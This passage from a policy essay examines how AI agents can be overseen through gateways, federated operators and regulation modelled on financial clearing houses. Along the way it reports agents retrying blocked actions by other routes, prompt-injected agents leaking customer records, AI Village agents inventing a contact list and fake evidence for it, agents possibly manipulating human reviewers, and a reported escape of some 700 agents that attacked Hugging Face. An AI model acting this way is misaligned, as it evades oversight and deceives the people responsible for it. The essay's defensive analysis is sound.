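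It can be hard to find out who made such a decision. In July 2025 the game store Steam removed a large number of adult games, and a smaller store, itch.io, hid thousands of adult works from its search results. An Australian campaign group had asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about sexual violence. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage Mastercard's brand. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions.

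Both accounts could be true, because a processor that fears a penalty may apply a network's rules strictly without being told to. But a developer whose lawful game had disappeared didn't know which company to ask to reverse the decision. The stores also had reason to remove too much, since they could lose the ability to take payments for every other game by keeping one disputed game. An agent's order can pass through just as many companies. If the plant's request fails, the router's operator may blame the model provider's policy, and the provider may blame a payment company's rule.

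### Can a website turn an agent away?

A website may want to exclude agents for its own reasons. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an agent. If the assistant had done so, Amazon could have blocked it.

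In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the injunction Amazon won on 9 March 2026, which barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. An appeals court suspended the injunction during the appeal.

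On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. Smith (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes whoever enters a computer without permission. In this case the user had entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly. He also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

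The ruling gives agents limited protection. Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept. Smith left open other legal claims and whether the outcome would change if Perplexity controlled the assistant more closely. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but many agents run in their provider's data centre and contact websites from there, so their providers may not be able to rely on the same reasoning. The ruling also does not stop screenshots of customers' account pages from going to Perplexity.

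The dispute shows a drawback of agent IDs. A shop can use an assistant's ID to report a malfunction, but it can also use the ID to turn the assistant away because it belongs to a competitor. Amazon sells its own AI agents, and Perplexity claimed, according to Jones Day, that the lawsuit was meant to protect Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon said that Perplexity's assistant created security risks and might choose worse products or prices. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of these harms weak. But a shop could want both to prevent harm and to protect its business, and a blocked user can't tell which motive was decisive.

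### When the provider is the risk

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has treated a provider's control over its own model as a danger. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude presented a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

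The government relied on two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

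This argument has some force, because an army that relied on a model could discover during an operation that the supplier had changed or restricted it, and no customer can inspect billions of parameters for a hidden change. But any company that hosts a model can change or restrict it, whether or not the company objects to any use, and a router's operator can rewrite every answer. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still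 stood in late November.

It also took time to establish how far the exclusion went. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the original measures as banning defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, but by then a cautious contractor might already have dropped it.

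The appeal came too late to prevent the exclusion. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March but told the appeals court that the formal determination arrived only on 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ran out on 2 September, 23 days before the court ruled.

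### Capture by people or by agents

A hub with strong controls over agents is also more useful to anyone who takes it over. Tomašev and colleagues would let the operators of an agent market revoke an untrustworthy agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its whole history for investigation. They acknowledge that this requires some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the agents themselves could capture. Whoever did so could switch off the checks, bypass them or use them against others. For example, a large seller with influence over the operators could have them label its competitors' agents untrustworthy.

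Capture by agents is more speculative, and the paper describes no case of it. A highly capable group of agents might, for example, manipulate the people who approve agents' actions or overwhelm them with requests. A reviewer who receives 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each.

To reduce the danger, Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene, and limits on how much power any agent or owner can accumulate. They also want to hide some of the thresholds that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. But hiding the thresholds would make capture harder to notice, because a user who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the operator applied it fairly.

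### Agents that work for the user

Kapoor and colleagues want to change whom an agent works for. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer who acts for one client, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker who deals with both sides. They expect most early agents to be "platform agents", go-betweens that large technology companies control and design for their own benefit. Such an agent might steer purchases towards sellers that pay the company. Switching to another agent would also become harder for the user as the agent learned more about her.

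Their alternative, an "agent advocate", would act only for its user and run on her machine or in an encrypted private cloud. It could search several shops without exposing her to their tracking and advertisements, and switch to a better service when one became available. Building such agents would require capable open models, affordable computing power, and interoperability rules to stop platforms from shutting them out.

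Kapoor and colleagues take several objections seriously. People may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI agent's loyalty, and a company that sells advocates could later decide to profit from its users. Criminals could use advocates too, and most earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that conditions are better this time because an advocate can use the existing platforms on its user's behalf, so she doesn't have to persuade her friends to leave them. This answers the point about earlier failures well, but it doesn't solve the problem of loyalty. Comet is a mixed case, because it runs on the user's computer and follows her instructions, but its assistant depends on directions from Perplexity's servers.

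Agent advocates would also need hubs. Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses, independent servers that would secure transactions between agents and watch for fraud and collusion. They doubt that clearinghouses would turn into platforms, because each would have only one function, while a platform combines many. SWIFT is a strong counterexample, since it did little more than carry messages and still gave governments the power to watch users and cut them off.

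### How much the usual safeguards help

The surest protection against surveillance is for the operator never to hold the data. The court's order couldn't recover conversations that OpenAI hadn't stored, and the operator of a sealed router can't read the traffic. But if the plant's gateway recorded only the time, the tool and the decision, an engineer could not tell from its log why an agent had ordered ten seals. Even a sparse log can reveal sensitive information, for example if it shows daily calls to an insolvency lawyer's booking service.

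Deleting records early reduces what a thief or a court can obtain. A gateway that keeps full logs for 30 days holds about a sixtieth of what it would have after five years. But some incidents are discovered much later than that. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover an incident from January 2026. Logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted before either discovery, and logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted before the second. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a month, or longer if a monitor has raised an alert, and a short record of each action for a year. A court can still order the operator to keep everything from the date of the order.

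Operators can also divide access so that nobody can search the logs alone. Requiring two people to approve each search is a weaker check if both answer to the same managers, and no check if an intruder controls both accounts, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM. An overseer from outside the company is harder to pressure, but needs to see the actual searches, not just the operator's description of them.

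Notice and appeal protect users more against being cut off than against being watched, because investigators rarely tell a suspect that they are reading her records. Faster appeals greatly reduce the harm from mistaken cutoffs. Suppose a hub cuts off 50 customers a year by mistake, and each loses $2,000 a day until access is restored. The mistakes cost $3 million if an appeal takes 30 days, and $200,000 if it takes two.

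Notice before the cut-off would prevent more of these losses, but it would also give a fraudster time to move agents elsewhere. The operator could give a week's warning in a dispute over contract terms. If an agent is stealing data, the operator could cut it off immediately and decide any appeal within two days. To appeal effectively, the customer needs to know the reason for the cut-off and reach someone with the authority to reverse it. If the agent was cut off for crossing a secret threshold, an independent reviewer could examine the rule and the evidence without revealing the threshold to the customer.

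## Can agents be overseen without a single point of failure?

A company can keep much of its oversight during a gateway failure if it decides in advance what each agent may do without the gateway. If it instead lets every action through (failing open), it has no oversight until the outage ends. Refusing every action (failing closed) stops the agents from working during that time.

### Exit doors and bank vaults

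Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on which mistake would do more harm. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an exit door that normally opens with a badge. In a power cut, it should fail open so that people can leave. A bank vault should fail closed if its badge reader can't reach the list of authorised staff.

After its June 2025 outage, Google promised that its request checks would fail open, letting requests through when the checks themselves break. In the incident report that Ventrata reproduces, this promise covers the checking system in general. It doesn't separate quota checks, where failing open does little harm, from checks on whether a customer may make the request at all, where failing open could let a stranger into a customer's database.

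No single setting suits everything an AI agent does, because its actions can differ greatly in risk. The bottling plant's purchasing agent looks up stock, writes to suppliers, spends money and cancels orders. If all of these actions fail open, someone planning a fraudulent payment has a reason to crash the gateway first, but if they all fail closed, crashing the gateway stops the plant's purchasing. Failing closed also works only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. Errico and colleagues warn that agents may keep trying a blocked operation by other routes.

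Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that the company can reverse, and sending actions with large or irreversible effects to a person. The same division works for outages. Treynor and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a system runs on saved data until the data is too old, then refuses requests.

### Twenty minutes without the gateway

Suppose a travel company has 200 agents that handle bookings, and its gateway fails for 20 minutes. The company has prepared a different response for each kind of action.

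| Action | During the outage | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading booking records | Continues, with a log on the local machine | The chance to block an improper read |
| Sending email | Waits in a queue | Up to 20 minutes |
| Paying | Continues, up to €50 per agent | Checks on each small payment, and all larger purchases |
| Deleting records | Refused | Any job that needs a deletion |

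The 200 agents can spend at most 200 × €50 = €10,000 without supervision. The likely loss is much smaller. If two agents go wrong during the outage, they can waste €100 between them.

The €10,000 limit holds only if the company grants the allowances before the outage and the agents can't change their own balances. Workers also have to share the allowance of the agent that started them. If each agent could start four workers with €50 each, the limit would rise to €50,000. The company should refill an allowance only after the gateway has checked what the agent spent. Otherwise, agents could spend €100,000 in a day if the gateway failed and recovered ten times.

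Payment networks have used a similar method for decades. Many chip cards can approve small purchases without contacting the bank, up to a running limit stored on the chip. The travel company could give each agent its own card number with a €50 limit. The bank would then enforce the limit even if someone tampered with the company's software.

Holding back the agent's email during the outage makes it safer to let the agent keep reading. Errico and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in a customer's message that make such an agent send out other customers' records. During the outage, the agent might still follow the instructions, but its email would wait in the queue until the gateway could inspect it. The company would also have to block the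 agent's access to the open web, because an agent can leak data by including it in the address of a page it requests.

When the gateway comes back online, it has to inspect the queued emails before releasing them and discard any that are out of date, such as a reminder for a train that has left. It also has to collect the local logs, which the company can use to check whether an agent read records it shouldn't have. The company can't undo such a read, so it may prefer to also block agents from reading especially sensitive records, such as passport scans, during an outage.

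### Central rules, local copies

A company needs a way to check its agents' calls while the gateway is down. In one design, a central team writes the rules and sends signed copies to small programs near the agents. Each program checks calls against its own copy, so a failure at the centre prevents rule changes but doesn't stop the checks. The programs must run where the agents can't alter them. Attested hardware could prove that each one is running the approved code.

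Local copies make it harder to enforce a shared limit. If five copies each apply the company's €1,000 limit for the day but can't contact one another, the agents could spend €5,000. The company has to divide the money beforehand, as it did with the €50 allowances, and some of it will sit unused with agents that don't need it. Copies that can also log in to other systems need their own keys, which gives thieves more places to steal keys from.

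Local copies also slow revocation, because an agent can keep working until its permission expires. If permissions last ten minutes, an agent may act for up to ten minutes after it is cut off.

A longer permission would help honest agents through an outage but give a cut-off agent more time. If agents renew their permissions every *r* minutes and each permission lasts *T* minutes, then

guaranteed working time in an outage = *T* − *r*

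longest delay after revocation = *T*

If agents renew their permissions every minute, a ten-minute permission guarantees only nine minutes of work during an outage. To get through the 20-minute outage, the travel company would need permissions that last 21 minutes, but a revoked agent could keep working for up to 21 minutes.

The company can shorten the usual delay by also sending a cancellation message to every local copy. The message normally arrives within seconds, so the full delay applies only when it can't get through. An attacker with a stolen permission might cause an outage to block the message. The company can limit the damage by using long-lasting permissions for reading and requiring a fresh check for every deletion.

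### Small releases and separate cells

A bad rule can still break every local copy if they all receive it at once. In a staged release, the operator sends a change to a few customers and checks for problems before sending it to more. Treynor and colleagues give the example of 5% of customers, then 20%, then everyone. They stress that the operator must be able to undo the change quickly.

The small first stage of a rollout can miss rare faults. If a rule breaks the agents of one customer in 1,000, a first stage of 50 customers has about a 5% chance of including an affected one. A stage can also pass without testing the new code, as happened with the code behind Google's outage. Google has therefore promised to keep new functions in critical software switched off by default, so its engineers can turn them on gradually, starting with Google's own projects.

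Staging also delays protection. If the operator waits an hour after each stage, a rule against a new attack reaches 80% of customers two hours late.

The operator can limit the damage from faults that get past the stages by dividing its customers into groups called cells. Each cell has its own servers, database and copy of the rules, so a crash in one leaves the others working. Treynor and colleagues, who call the cells shards, use an example to show how much time this gives engineers.

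A service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for 53 minutes a year. In one example, failures in five other services that it depends on take up 26 of those minutes, which leaves 27 for its own. The example divides the service into five cells and assumes one complete outage a year and three that each affect a single cell. Each of the smaller outages counts as a fifth of a complete one, which makes the total 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Engineers therefore have 27 ÷ 1.6, or about 17 minutes, to end each outage. Without cells, all four outages would be complete and engineers would have less than seven minutes for each. That is too little, because the example allows two minutes to detect a problem and another five for an engineer to start investigating.

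With this isolation, cells can't share spare capacity. If a gateway's Australian and North American cells are fully separate, a busy Australian cell can't use idle North American servers. But sharing capacity can spread disruption. On 20 October, a power failure cut off one zone in Google Cloud's UK region (Google Cloud, 2026). Work moved to other zones and regions, which temporarily caused delays and errors across the wider UK region. The main disruption took 6 hours and 8 minutes to resolve. Strict isolation would have kept the extra load off the other zones, but the affected customers' work couldn't have moved elsewhere.

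Cells also make it harder to notice what many agents are doing together. If a rumoured seal shortage brings 3,000 calls a minute to a supplier that can handle 2,000, each of five cells carries only 600. The operator can have the cells send their totals to a common monitor, or give each cell a limit of 400 calls a minute. The fixed limit works even when the monitor is down, but it turns away legitimate calls if one cell is busy and the others are idle.

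### A spare that works and a monitor that stays up

A second provider is useful only if it doesn't depend on whatever stopped the first one. Treynor and colleagues warn that distance is a poor guide to independence, and that two different systems close together may be safer than two copies of one system far apart. The company also has to keep the same rules at both providers and protect a second set of keys.

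BTW Media points out that switching to a spare gateway may require the same central control that is down, for example to approve a new credential. The company should therefore give the spare gateway its keys and rules in advance. If the company has a strict availability target, it should also make the switch automatic, because waiting for a person may use up the year's permitted downtime.

Using models from different companies doesn't help if the agents share bad information. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked an agent running Claude to find the list, that agent created an empty file with a plausible name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching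 for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

Monitoring has to run outside the system it monitors. Some customers lost their monitoring in Google's June 2025 cloud outage. Google then promised to keep its monitoring and customer notices working even when its cloud and main monitoring products are down.

For an agent gateway, the monitor could be a small program hosted by another provider that sends two test calls every minute, one that the gateway should accept and one that it should refuse. If the gateway accepts both, it is running but no longer checking anything. If it refuses both, it may be blocking legitimate work. The monitor needs only a harmless test account. If it also copied the gateway's logs, it would create another store of sensitive data to protect.

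### Switching it off on purpose

Google's Chubby shows how a very reliable service can become dangerous. Chubby is an internal system that other programs use to coordinate, for instance to choose the primary copy of a database. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that engineers built services that couldn't work without it, so its rare failures caused outages that the public noticed.

Google's solution was to schedule deliberate outages of Chubby. It sets a target for how much of the time Chubby should work, and if real failures haven't used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, engineers shut down the worldwide version. With a target of 99.99%, the permitted downtime would be about 13 minutes in 90 days. Engineers therefore find out soon after they make a service too dependent on Chubby. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users come to rely on the performance they actually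 get, whatever the operator has promised.

A gateway's operator could do the same, starting with one cell at a quiet hour. The travel company would learn whether its agents wait, flood the gateway with retries or find a way around it, and whether engineers can still stop them. Reid and colleagues recommend testing agent systems with other faults, such as delayed answers, missing worker agents and tools that return conflicting results.

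Rehearsing a shutdown interrupts real work, and if some actions are allowed to proceed when checks are unavailable, real agents can take those actions unchecked during the rehearsal. The company can start with test accounts and simulated payments, but it will learn less from these than from a live shutdown, because they include only the dependencies that someone remembered to copy.

### What several operators can see and enforce

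All these designs can still belong to one company. Federated oversight divides the work between several operators. Each supervises its own agents and shares identities, alerts and revocations with the others. If one operator's gateway fails, the others can keep supervising their own agents.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules all the agents share. They compare the federated setting to international aviation, where two countries' regulators and air traffic controllers can handle the same flight because they follow a common framework.

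| Setting | What an operator can see | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | All the agents' actions and messages, if it logs them | Permissions, limits and shutdown for every agent |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Its own agents, plus the records and alerts that others share | Full control of its own agents; the shared platform can limit or suspend the rest |
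| Open: no common authority | Its own agents, plus whatever strangers can prove about theirs | Control of its own agents, and whether to deal with others |

Federated operators have to combine their records to reconstruct what happened between them. If the bottling plant and its supplier belong to the same federation, each can sign a log of its own agent's actions. If the plant's log shows an order for one seal and the supplier's shows an order for ten, investigators know where the records diverge. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits a company to its account but doesn't prove the account is true.

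Operators can share warnings without sharing all their data. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 SWIFT trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by exchanging patterns instead of customer data.

The operators also need to agree on how many alerts it takes to block an agent. Suppose five operators each detect 40% of harmful agents and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, all independently.

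| Rule for blocking an agent everywhere | Harmful agents blocked | Harmless agents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one operator raises an alert | 92% | 4.9% |
| At least two operators raise an alert | 66% | 0.1% |

A sensible compromise would be to slow an agent down after one alert and suspend it after two. This also makes it harder for one member to shut out a competitor's agents with a false report. The agent's operator should be able to revoke the agent everywhere immediately, since an operator has less reason to lie about its own agent.

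A revocation takes longer to reach other organisations. If each member collects the list of revoked agents every five minutes and its local copies accept permissions for ten minutes, a revoked agent may keep acting elsewhere for up to 15 minutes. The delay can be much longer if an agent's authority isn't checked again during a job. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone and must use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would give it time to object.

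In an open setting, there may be nobody to send a revocation to. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes decentralised identifiers, which link an agent's ID to a public key and an address where others can reach it. They let a stranger check the agent's signature without an account on a common platform. But Reid and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Decentralised systems therefore use short-lived credentials, which are awkward for agents that run for months.

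An ID also needs to link to a responsible person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. If an alert system counted each agent as an independent witness, one person with many agents could outvote many honest operators.

### How the hub comes back

Federated systems tend to acquire new hubs. If every operator exchanges alerts directly with all the others, *N* operators need *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 connections. Five operators need 10, but 1,000 need 499,500. Du and colleagues warn of this quadratic growth in connections between agents. Operators can avoid it by sending alerts through a common exchange, but its failure would then affect them all. They can reduce this risk by keeping local copies of the exchange's lists and running several exchanges.

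Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on web standards, argues in RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), that a decentralised design can't guarantee a decentralised result. The RFC series includes many of the internet's technical standards, but this paper is informational and doesn't set one.

Email is one of his main examples. Anyone may run a mail server, and all servers can exchange messages. But fighting spam made servers much harder to run, so many people and companies handed the job to large providers. If a large provider treats a small server's mail as spam, the small operator loses contact with many people and has little recourse. The chat protocol XMPP also lets independent servers exchange messages, but companies could use it for closed services because nobody could make them connect to other servers.

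Agent oversight faces similar pressures. Operators would have to filter out false alerts, which favours those with more data and staff, and small companies might pay a large one to do it. The need to find agents could also create a hub. Du and colleagues compare finding an agent to using a search engine, because a buyer needs a ranked list of suitable agents, not just the address of one it already knows. Whoever ranks the agents can favour some and place others too low for buyers to notice.

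Verifying agents' identities may even require a hub. Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as a model. It issues the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, and it spread widely because it was automatic and free. A similar issuer for agents would make their identities easy to check, but a great many agents would then depend on it.

Nottingham still sees a role for decentralised standards, which he thinks should make it easy for users to change providers. He also thinks unavoidable chokepoints need rules about who controls them. Even a federation with three large operators would be safer than a single compulsory gateway if the bottling plant could move its rules, logs and agent IDs from one operator to another in a day.

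### What has been tried with agents

Staged release, cells, outside monitoring and rehearsed outages come from cloud services. They should work for much of a gateway's own software, which can crash for the same reasons as any other program. They are a weaker guide to what agents will do when the gateway becomes unavailable, because agents, unlike ordinary programs, may look for another way to finish their jobs.

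Fu and colleagues tested local checks with agents more directly when they gave Claude Code a list of permitted websites and packages. They measured detection but not how well the checks would work during an outage.

Shared identity is already in commercial use. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay opened to some Australian cardholders in January 2026. It lets the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made a purchase. In a small example of revocation, AI Village's operator banned o3 after months of false information, but the ban applied only on that platform.

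Neither case shows how quickly several operators could cut off an agent together. A federation could measure this by giving a harmless test agent a credential, revoking the credential without warning, and timing how long each member keeps accepting it. The federation could then repeat the test with its alert exchange switched off.

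## How should critical intermediaries be regulated?

Financial regulators have the most experience of deliberately creating a chokepoint. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments agreed to move standardised derivatives into clearing houses. They then needed further rules to keep the clearing houses from causing another crisis.

### A hub that governments made compulsory

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks mostly traded these contracts directly with one another, and no regulator knew how much each bank owed the rest. The insurer AIG had sold more protection against defaults than it could pay out on. In September 2008 the US government lent it $85 billion so that its failure wouldn't spread to the banks that relied on it.

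Once two banks agree on a trade, a clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, so each bank deals only with the clearing house. If one bank fails, the clearing house still pays the other. To afford this, it takes a deposit from each bank, called margin, and adjusts it at least daily as prices move. The banks also pay into a shared default fund, which covers losses larger than a failed bank's deposit.

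Regulators gained a record of all the cleared trades, a place to demand larger deposits, and an orderly way to deal with a failed bank. Such a procedure had already worked when Lehman Brothers collapsed. The London clearing house LCH wound up the bank's interest-rate swaps, with a face value of about $9 trillion, in a few weeks, and the margin Lehman had deposited covered the losses.

But clearing also concentrated risk. In September 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader couldn't cover his losses at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. The losses used up €107 million of a €166 million default fund, and members who had never dealt with him had to refill it. In March 2020, as markets fell, clearing houses around the world raised their margin requirements by about $300 billion. This protected the clearing houses but took cash from members, who needed it most at that time.

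### When clearing reduces exposure

Clearing helps most when debts run in a circle. If bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C the same and C owes A the same, a clearing house can cancel all three debts. But clearing can also separate debts that would otherwise cancel. Suppose A owes B $100 million on interest-rate swaps, and B owes A $80 million on credit derivatives. If A fails, B loses only the $20 million difference. If only the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, B must still pay the clearing house $80 million and can lose the full $100 million on the swaps.

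In 2011 the economists Darrell Duffie and Haoxiang Zhu worked out which effect is larger. They assumed *N* dealers who trade *K* equally risky and unrelated kinds of derivative. Clearing one kind reduces the average exposure only if

*K* < *N*² ÷ (4(*N* − 1))

For ten dealers, the limit is about 2.8 kinds of derivative, so clearing one kind helps if they trade two kinds and hurts if they trade three or more. With four kinds, clearing one would help only if there were at least 15 dealers. The same model shows, for ten dealers and four kinds, that the number of clearing houses also matters.

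| Arrangement | Average exposure (no clearing = 100) |
|---|---|
| One kind cleared | 103 |
| Each kind cleared by a separate clearing house | 67 |
| All four kinds cleared by one clearing house | 33 |

The calculation favours a single large hub. It includes what a dealer could lose to the clearing house, but not the wider damage if the clearing house failed.

In 2012, international regulators issued 24 principles for clearing houses, payment systems and similar bodies. The largest clearing houses must hold enough resources to survive the failure of their two biggest members at once. All these bodies must offer fair and open access. They should also plan to restore critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption and complete the day's settlements by the end of that day.

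Those principles don't apply to cloud companies, but the two-hour target is a useful benchmark. The June 2025 outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare each lasted between two and three hours, whereas AWS took about 14 hours to recover fully that October. But if a gateway goes down because someone has broken into it, restarting it within two hours may let the intruder back in.

The analogy between clearing houses and agent gateways fails in several ways. A gateway has no debts to cancel, so it lacks the saving that Duffie and Zhu measured. A clearing house loses money if it accepts a reckless member, while a gateway's operator usually bears little of the harm from a reckless agent. Clearing houses set margin from years of price data, but nobody has comparable records of what agents' mistakes cost. Regulators could enforce clearing because the dealers were licensed firms with a lot to lose, whereas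 a fraudster running a public model at home has no licence to lose. The analogy fits best when a bank's own agents make payments, because the bank is licensed and the loss is in money.

### Suppliers that banks can't easily replace

Regulators have since extended their supervision from financial hubs to the technology companies that serve them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage their suppliers. It also lets EU regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly.

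To choose those suppliers, regulators collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then assessed how much damage each supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether it supports essential functions, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data centre and network companies, and suppliers of technology made for finance.

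The regulator that oversees a supplier can demand information, inspect its premises and issue recommendations. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the regulator can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue a day for up to six months. A supplier with annual revenue of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day. This fine doesn't apply to a supplier that ignores a recommendation, but as a last resort national regulators can order financial firms to stop using that supplier. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because their customers can't leave quickly. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control the EU will have over American cloud companies.

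*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) gives an early measure of how often outside suppliers cause technology failures at financial firms. If the share is a third, supervising those suppliers well is worthwhile but would not prevent most failures.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them jointly. Supervision of the first four, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the total reached nine on 17 November. At least six of the nine are known mainly for cloud services, investment or financial data.

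Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the EU list in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria eventually but gave no timetable. One of DORA's oversight directors indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A company may welcome supervision because banks are more likely to trust a supplier that regulators inspect.

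The rules fit agent intermediaries unevenly.

| Intermediary | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gateway sold by Amazon, Google or Microsoft | The EU and the UK supervise its owner |
| Anthropic's or OpenAI's own service | Not on the EU list, though regulators expect AI developers to qualify |
| Independent hosted router, such as OpenRouter | Not on the EU list |
| Open-source gateway that a bank runs itself | The bank must manage the risk |
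| Any gateway used only by firms outside finance | Outside both regimes |

The bottling plant falls in the last row of the table. A hosted router could fail and stop the agents of thousands of factories and shops without qualifying as critical, because under both regimes that status depends on harm to finance. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers many cloud and network companies in other sectors. It requires them to manage security risks and report incidents, but it has no equivalent of DORA's joint oversight of a few critical suppliers.

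Open-source software is even harder to regulate. If a thousand banks each run their own copy of the same gateway package, no supplier has a contract with all of them, but one compromised release could affect every bank that installs it. A regulator could find this shared dependence only by asking the banks which software they run.

### Make risky actions pass a supervised point

Supporters of compulsory routing argue that agents act so quickly and unpredictably that investigating afterwards is too late, so somebody accountable has to check dangerous actions before they happen. Tomašev and colleagues propose one version of this, in which agents get outside data only through vetted gateways. The obvious precedent is clearing, which regulators required instead of letting each bank decide whether it was worthwhile.

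*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the argument but does not call for compulsory gateways. Regulation usually assumes that a regulated firm understands and controls its tools. A bank that rents an agent may not know the model's weaknesses or what an intermediate supplier changed, and some risks arise only when the parts work together. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover the whole supply chain and to be active instead of reactive. Microsoft, which such rules would cover, helped fund the research.

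A routing law might require agents to use a licensed gateway for payments above $10,000, changes to hospital systems or orders for hazardous chemicals. It would work best where the recipient is already a licensed business. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks the gateway's signature, just as a dealer must refuse certain trades unless they are cleared. Police couldn't easily require that signature on a tip form, because the rule would also turn away people submitting tips themselves.

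The law also wouldn't physically stop an agent from breaking out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes how agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 700 agents carried out the attack, and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. A duty to use a supervised gateway would have given the authorities a clear breach to punish, but it wouldn't have closed the security hole the agents used.

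### Let hubs grow, then make them prove they can recover

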